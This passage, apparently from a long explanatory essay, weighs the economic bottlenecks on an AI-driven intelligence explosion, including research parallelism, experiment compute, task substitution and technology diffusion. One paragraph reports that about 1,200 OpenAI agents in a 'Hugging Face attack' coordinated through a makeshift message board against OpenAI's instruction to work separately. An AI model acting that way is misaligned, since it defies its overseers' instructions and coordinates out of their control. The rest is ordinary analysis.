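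Even the third case could bring a large change. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the ceiling sharply in one jump. If *P* rose tenfold at the start and there were enough researchers to use it, each doubling would take about five weeks instead of a year, and growth would then stay at that rate.

We can't tell from past progress which case applies. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held research back more than a lack of ways to divide the work, so companies have rarely reached the ceiling. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9, high enough for accelerating growth in the usual models. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. Trammell's ceiling could be such a bottleneck, although he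 too thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

### Experiments in sequence

More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at the same time, but it doesn't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the last. Trammell considers trying every possible model at once instead. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to try a few possibilities and use the results to choose the next ones.

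Suppose the gains from different changes to a training method follow a bell curve with an average of zero. The best of ten random changes would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a thousand 3.2 and the best of a million 4.9. If gains add up, a team that tests ten changes a week and keeps the best one each week would gain about 18 standard deviations in 12 weeks. That is almost four times the gain from testing a million changes in a single week and keeping the best.

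Testing more changes still helps in this example. A team that tests a thousand changes a week gains 39 standard deviations in 12 weeks, about twice as much as the team that tests ten. The advantage would be larger if a few ideas were far better than the rest, as they may be in AI research. But running 100 times as many experiments would not reduce 12 weeks of work to a few hours.

### Coordinating a million researchers

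Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas worth testing and each researcher picks one at random. A thousand researchers would test about 632 of them and 5,000 would test about 993, so a million could add only about seven more. With perfect coordination, 1,000 researchers would be enough to test them all. Any additional researchers would have to find new ideas, some of which would depend on the results of the first tests.

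AI researchers might duplicate work more than human researchers do, because copies of the same model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that companies will eventually be able to make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams, but says that AI teams are much less varied today.

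AI researchers have an advantage in other ways, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and experimental records directly. In the earlier example of Brooks's rule, ten newcomers made a software project two weeks late because their colleagues had to train them. If the newcomers had needed no training, the project would have finished a month early.

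AI systems can already coordinate in fairly large groups. Chan and colleagues describe how the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack worked together through a makeshift message board, although OpenAI had told them to work separately. But breaking into computers differs from doing research, and 1,200 agents is far fewer than a million.

### Are there enough chips for the experiments?

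AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas, so a company that runs more of them may have less computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats human labour, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers as separate inputs. It cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

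The money saved by replacing researchers with AI would not fund many more experiments. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites an estimate that staff account for 18% of the cost of training a leading model. If AI replaced them all at no cost and the company spent the savings on hardware, its hardware budget would rise by only 22%. The larger workforce would produce many more ideas, but the company could not test them all.

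How much this matters depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments with the computing power it needs to train one leading model. When its software becomes twice as efficient, it can train a better model on the same chips. It can still run only 100 experiments if useful ones have to grow in proportion to that model, but 200 if they can stay the same size. After ten doublings, it could run 100 experiments in the first case and more than 100,000 in the second.

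Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the models, but they think it is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may not show what works in much larger models, although researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones. Tadepalli cites a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Wu for the related concern that experiments and research labour may be strong complements, so that more of one would be of little use without more of the other.

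The best reply is that AI could learn more from each experiment. Forethought points out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, a skill it calls research taste. It estimates that each 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes with enough improvement in a model's taste to double the progress from a given amount of computing power. If models gain 14 or 15 points a year, that progress would grow roughly ninefold each year.

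*TasteVal* applies this estimate to the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will progress once it has automated coding. Better taste alone made progress accelerate in 88% of simulations with 4.6 points per doubling, compared with 51% under an earlier assumption of about 8 points. These results assume that the recent trend continues, and they depend on assumptions about parts of research taste that the test does not measure. They show that a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion, but they don't show how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

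### Faster researchers

AI researchers may also think faster than people, which would help with problems that a larger team can't divide. If a problem needs 100 days of sequential thought at human speed, a million researchers working at that speed would still take 100 days, but one who thinks a thousand times as fast would take 2.4 hours.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) imagine an AI scientist of this kind going from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. The example suits the argument because Einstein relied mostly on experiments others had already done. When a project needs new experiments, faster thinking shortens only the time between them, so the time the experiments take still limits the gain, as Amdahl's formula describes.

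### Sandberg's list

Loosemore and Goertzel were replying to Sandberg, who had asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could improve itself. He suggested seven factors, and the table combines the two economic ones.

| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pay for such an important technology | Well, as investment in AI is already enormous |
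| Slow experiments | Better researchers would find faster ways to experiment | Uncertain |
| Complex software | AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware | Poorly, if the hardware takes years to make |
| Too little hardware | This would slow only the early stages | Fairly well, if one company can run millions of AI researchers |
| Slow communication | Research has enough separate parts to keep every AI busy | Uncertain for very large numbers |
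| The speed of light | Electronic signals are so much faster than those in the brain that there is plenty of room to speed up | Well, for the first thousandfold gain |

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that more scientists would find faster ways to experiment. They point out that companies complain about the cost and shortage of good scientists, not about how slowly nature works. They think it would be a strange coincidence if both the supply of scientists and the speed of nature were limiting research at once.

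This is a good reason to think that doubling the number of scientists would help, and Trammell would agree. But it is weak evidence about the effect of having a thousand times as many, because a limit can be well above the current number of scientists and still far below a thousand times that number. AI companies now complain about shortages of chips and electricity as well as researchers.

The two also define an explosion broadly. They have in mind a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence, and would count even a rise that took a century as an explosion "of sorts". Slow experiments are much less of an obstacle to a century-long rise than to one that takes a year.

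### Work that AI can't do

Thorstad argues that research gets harder because of the problems themselves, not because of who works on them. Drug companies had more than forty new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He accepts that AI may be better than people at mastering a growing body of knowledge, but thinks AI researchers would also find the easiest discoveries first.

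His critics mostly accept this and include it in their equations. They object more to his claim that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of the whole process. In his example, speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times as fast. This limit assumes that the other tenth never changes, and that doing more of the fast work can't make up for doing less of the slow work.

Tadepalli drops both assumptions. In his model AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. Even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by a factor of at most

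(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks and σ is 0, research output can rise by at most Thorstad's factor of ten. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is a factor of 367. The table shows the gain in research output for different amounts of AI labour, relative to the labour of the human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1,000 times as much AI labour | A million times as much | Unlimited |
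|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 times | 5.9 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 207 times | 363 times | 367 times |
| 99% | 959 times | 92,000 times | 134,000 times |

Once AI labour is plentiful, the range of tasks AI can do matters far more than the number of AI researchers. A million times as much labour helps little if AI can do only half of the work. But the limit in the last column rises as AI improves, so a bottleneck that is severe today may not be severe in a few years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

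In Tadepalli's model, an explosion on a fixed number of chips requires each doubling of research to double both the limit in the last column and the amount of AI labour the chips can supply more than once. He estimates that the limit doubles 3.45 times and the labour supply 1.07 times, though both ranges extend well below one. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The labour supply grows less than the limit in 80% of them, so in this model a company is more likely to run short of AI researchers than to be held back by tasks that only people can do.

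These replies weaken Thorstad's argument about tasks more than his argument about time. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and sets no limit on how much extra research effort can speed up progress. In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, would produce a singularity within six years. TSMC's first large factory in Arizona took four and a half years to reach volume production, so six years would leave time for little more than one round of new chip factories. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training could hold back progress.

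### An experiment

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and seeing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and then test whether better coordination tools raise that size.

He has in mind the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. People already compete in the NanoGPT speedrun to train it to a set level of performance in the shortest time. Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research* that contestants can change almost anything except the training and validation data.

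The experiment has to separate the difficulty of dividing the work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It could give 1,000 agents one day and 100 agents ten days, starting from the same version of the model, so that both groups do the same total amount of work. If the smaller group got further, the gap would show how much progress is lost by working in parallel. Both groups would also need the same total computing power for experiments, or the result might reflect a shortage of chips instead.

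A small model is convenient for testing because each training run is short, but this also makes the results harder to apply to leading models, whose training takes months. Agents might also find it easier to divide up work on a problem that has a clear score than on open-ended research.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment yet. In a July 2026 talk, Bakouch described using the speedrun to study automated research, so much of the set-up already exists. Measuring the ceiling would also require comparing groups of very different sizes.

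## Would faster AI development make other technologies arrive sooner?

Faster AI development would probably make other technologies arrive sooner, but some would speed up far more than others. Mathematics and software could speed up almost as soon as AI did, while new medicines would still have to go through trials and new energy systems would still have to be built. Lags might therefore delay most of the effects of an intelligence explosion for years without preventing the explosion itself.

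### Discovery and delivery

An AI company can test a change to its software within days, but a new drug takes about eight years to get from its first clinical trials to approval. If AI let companies find ten times as many promising drugs a year from 2030, approvals would not rise much until 2038, though people who fell ill in 2040 would have far more drugs to choose from. This delay would not slow AI development, which does not depend on new drugs.

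AI researchers seem to expect a delay between human-level AI and faster progress in other technologies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers imagined that human-level AI already existed. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Those figures have not changed since 2016. The survey had no question about what would cause the delay, so the answers show only that many researchers don't expect other technologies to speed up immediately.

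### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years. Those ten years would start soon after AI systems could together do as much research as all human scientists. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this would probably happen within two decades. If the progress of 1925 to 2025 had been compressed into ten years starting in 1925, people would have flown nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925 and walked on the Moon in mid-1929.

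Their estimate comes from the same kind of growth model as Ord's, which accounts for duplicated work and for discoveries becoming harder over time. In this model, progress becomes ten times as fast if research effort immediately rises 21.5-fold. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace, reaching about 620 times its starting level after ten years (21.5 × 1.4^10). In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

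That version of the model counts only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse then add laboratories and manual work as a separate input. They assume thinking makes up 70% of the total, because labour accounts for about that share of research spending. If nobody builds any more laboratories, research effort would have to rise about 10,000-fold, which is still far less than AI would supply.

They accept that drug trials and many other experiments take time, but think AI would make much better use of each one. It might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking to design an experiment and analyse its results. It could also reanalyse old data, and simulations could replace some experiments in fields such as materials science. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, which robots could later run. Any remaining delay of a few years would only postpone the fast decade.

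MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average, so slow fields need not hold back fast ones. Medicine could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology supplied the whole century's worth of advances. That may be true, but people waiting for a cure would still be without one. The economy might also gain less than this suggests, because a field that advances very quickly can shrink as a share of output. American farming, for example, became far more productive in the twentieth century and now accounts for less than 1% of the country's output.

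### How far can thinking replace laboratories?

The 10,000-fold estimate assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and laboratories, so more thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories. The table shows the most that thinking alone could achieve at lower elasticities, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's other assumptions but leaving out the growing difficulty of research.

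| Elasticity of substitution | Largest speed-up from unlimited thinking with the same laboratories |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 0.61 | 4.1 times |
| 0.72 | 10 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-written code and the human work that follows it, and Tadepalli used 0.61 for different research tasks. Neither figure covers laboratories, but if the elasticity between thinking and laboratory work is in that range, no amount of thinking would make progress ten times as fast without more laboratories.

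With an elasticity of 0.5, having ten times as many laboratories would raise the limit from 2.5 to about 14. The speed of progress then depends on how quickly people and robots can build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time. Industry then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 16-fold in ten. That would be ample, but in 2025 the two compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", and this growth could start only once robots did nearly all the manual work.

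*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is less confident about experiments that must happen one after another. A footnote tests a version of the model, suggested by Trammell, in which additional researchers have less and less to do. In this version, ten million times as much research makes progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. The paper says its case then no longer seems clear, especially once that difficulty is included.

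### If people still do some of the work

In *What if we could automate invention?*, published in New Things Under the Sun, the economist Matt Clancy explains why full and partial automation would have such different results. He simplifies a 2019 model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which invention consists of many tasks, all of them essential. Technology advances in steps, and each step needs twice as much work on every task as the one before. The number of human inventors doubles every century, so without automation each step takes a century.

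If robots do everything, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them, each step takes a fifth as long as the last. But if people still have to do some tasks, those tasks limit how fast each step can go. Suppose AI takes over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year. The people who did those tasks move to the others, so the number of people on each remaining task grows by about 3% a year, including population growth. That number doubles every 23 years, and each step eventually takes that long too. Progress is then more than four times as fast as with people alone, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

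Clancy gives only the eventual pace for partial automation. The table also shows calculations of how many years the first few steps would take, and adds two other cases.

| Tasks AI takes over | First step | Second step | Third step | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.3% of the remainder each year | 56 | 32 | 27 | 23 |
| 6% of the remainder each year | 35 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
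| 90% at once, then no more | 14 | 24 | 39 | 100 |
| All of them (Clancy's example) | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | Ever shorter |

So even without full automation, this model allows a century's worth of progress to eventually happen in a decade, if AI keeps taking over about 6% of the remaining tasks each year. The first century's worth would take 35 years. If AI took over nine-tenths of the tasks at once, the next century's worth would take 14 years, but progress would then slow again. Even the 14-year figure is optimistic, because it assumes that inventors could immediately switch to the remaining work, such as running laboratory experiments.

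The result also depends on every task being essential. If researchers can make the same discoveries with fewer experiments and more data analysis, AI that can only analyse data may be almost as useful as AI that can do everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on this kind of substitution. Clancy thinks the work only people can do will probably be an important bottleneck in much of innovation.

### From a working product to wide use

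A technology can exist for decades before many people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so the term does not imply small effects.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, users learn what to do with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Safety rules and legal liability slow the later stages. Doctors, for example, have to consider malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11%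 in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Institutions can be slower still. Air traffic control relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI. For example, a model can't change a hospital's legal duties by improving its own design. But they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

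Slow adoption might also slow AI development. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. If he is right, slow adoption could directly limit recursive self-improvement. But the argument applies more to driving or nursing than to AI research, because AI companies can have their models practise research in-house.

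The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, also expects long delays. He thinks new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware takes longer. A technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy. Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse these timescales with one another and with the much faster rise and fall of hype.

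Self-driving cars are one of Brooks's examples. He heard a talk about one driving on a German motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small number for the city. His examples show that long delays are common, but not that every delay has to be so long. Container shipping, one of his 50-year cases, began in 1956 and had transformed ports and trade well before 2006.

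Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, points out that making electricity almost free to generate would have only a minor effect in the short term, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Even if an AI system designed a perfect fusion reactor, people would still have to build and maintain the power lines.

Harmful uses may face fewer delays. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability affects the economy, but that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology. Criminals might therefore use a new biological method years before doctors could.

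### How long technologies take to spread

Graedel puts the typical turnover time of technical systems at 20 to 70 years. Gadgets and appliances can take less than ten years, and infrastructure can take more than 70 to 100. He doesn't define turnover exactly, but his examples use the same 10%-to-90% measure as his figures for radio and coal. By this measure, cars took 13 years to replace horses on American roads, and railways took 47 years to spread in France. Graedel associates slow spread with large systems that need new infrastructure and depend on other technologies.

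The early period that this measure leaves out can be long. Graedel uses a logistic curve, on which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On this curve, getting from 1% to 10% takes about 55% as long as getting from 10% to 90%. A technology with a diffusion time of 40 years would have already taken about 22 years to get from 1% to 10%.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread between countries over two centuries. For each country, they estimated how long each technology took to arrive after its invention and how intensively people then used it. They inferred both from the curve of use over time, since a late arrival moves the curve to the right and lighter use lowers it.

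Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. The study measures how much countries use a technology, not how quickly its use grows, so it doesn't show that technologies now spread more slowly within countries, though people sometimes read it that way. If the pattern holds, AI-designed technologies might reach most countries quickly and still do little for many people there.

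AI could avoid some of these delays by designing products that work with existing infrastructure. Graedel thinks some recent technologies, such as mobile phones, seemed to spread unusually fast because they did this. But it is easier for some products, such as a new drug sold through existing pharmacies, than for others, such as a new kind of power station connected to an old grid.

### How fast is AI itself spreading?

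ChatGPT's weekly users increased eightfold, from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI. Over the same period, the share of American businesses using AI to produce goods or services increased about two and a half times, from just under 4% to about 10%, according to the US Census Bureau's survey.

The two figures count different things. The ChatGPT figure includes anyone in the world who uses it once a week, perhaps for homework or a recipe. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Some employees use ChatGPT without telling the manager who fills in the survey. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a business may first have to train staff, protect its data and change how it works.

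The Census Bureau later widened its question to cover AI in any part of a business, which raised the figure immediately. With the new question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that rise is part of a logistic curve that ends with every business using AI, getting from 10% to 90% would take about 12 years, slightly less than colour television took in the United States. But rounding in the two percentages alone would allow anything from 9 to 16 years, and the curve might level off long before 100%.

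Neither count measures how much people use AI. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about 25% more done while using it. At that rate, even using AI for every working hour would raise productivity by only about 25%, so large economic effects would require better AI as well as wider use.

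Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. They say that most of those users were curious people trying something new, and that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. This criticism of the chart is fair, but the figure of 800 million shows that growth did not stay slow.

Another of their examples suggests that some barriers can fall quickly. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the type of model automatically. OpenAI removed this obstacle by changing the product, without waiting for people to change their habits, but a product change would not remove a legal requirement or reorganise a hospital.

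### What each side expects

Both sides expect much the same over the next year or two. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI becoming superhuman within a few years, often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, and they answer that it will be much like 2025. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities advance rapidly, so an impressive new model would not be evidence against their view. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect their fast decade to begin until AI can match all human researchers, and they allow for a lag of a few years after that, so ordinary economic growth in 2027 would not be evidence against their view either.

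The predictions differ more once AI does most research. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, mathematics and computational biology should speed up first. Fields that need laboratories should follow within a few years, as companies build more labs and robots begin to run them. The number of drugs entering trials would rise sharply, years before the number of approvals did. Their case would look weak if AI had done most of the thinking in these fields for about five years and none of this had happened.

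Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI's abilities to grow much faster than people's use of them, with hospitals, courts and other heavily regulated organisations among the slowest to change. The best evidence against their view would be rapid change in one of those places, such as most of a country's hospitals reorganising their work around AI within two or three years. The share of working hours in which people use AI would also be a better test than the number of people who have tried it. If that share rose from a few per cent to half within three years, the usual barriers to diffusion would have weakened.
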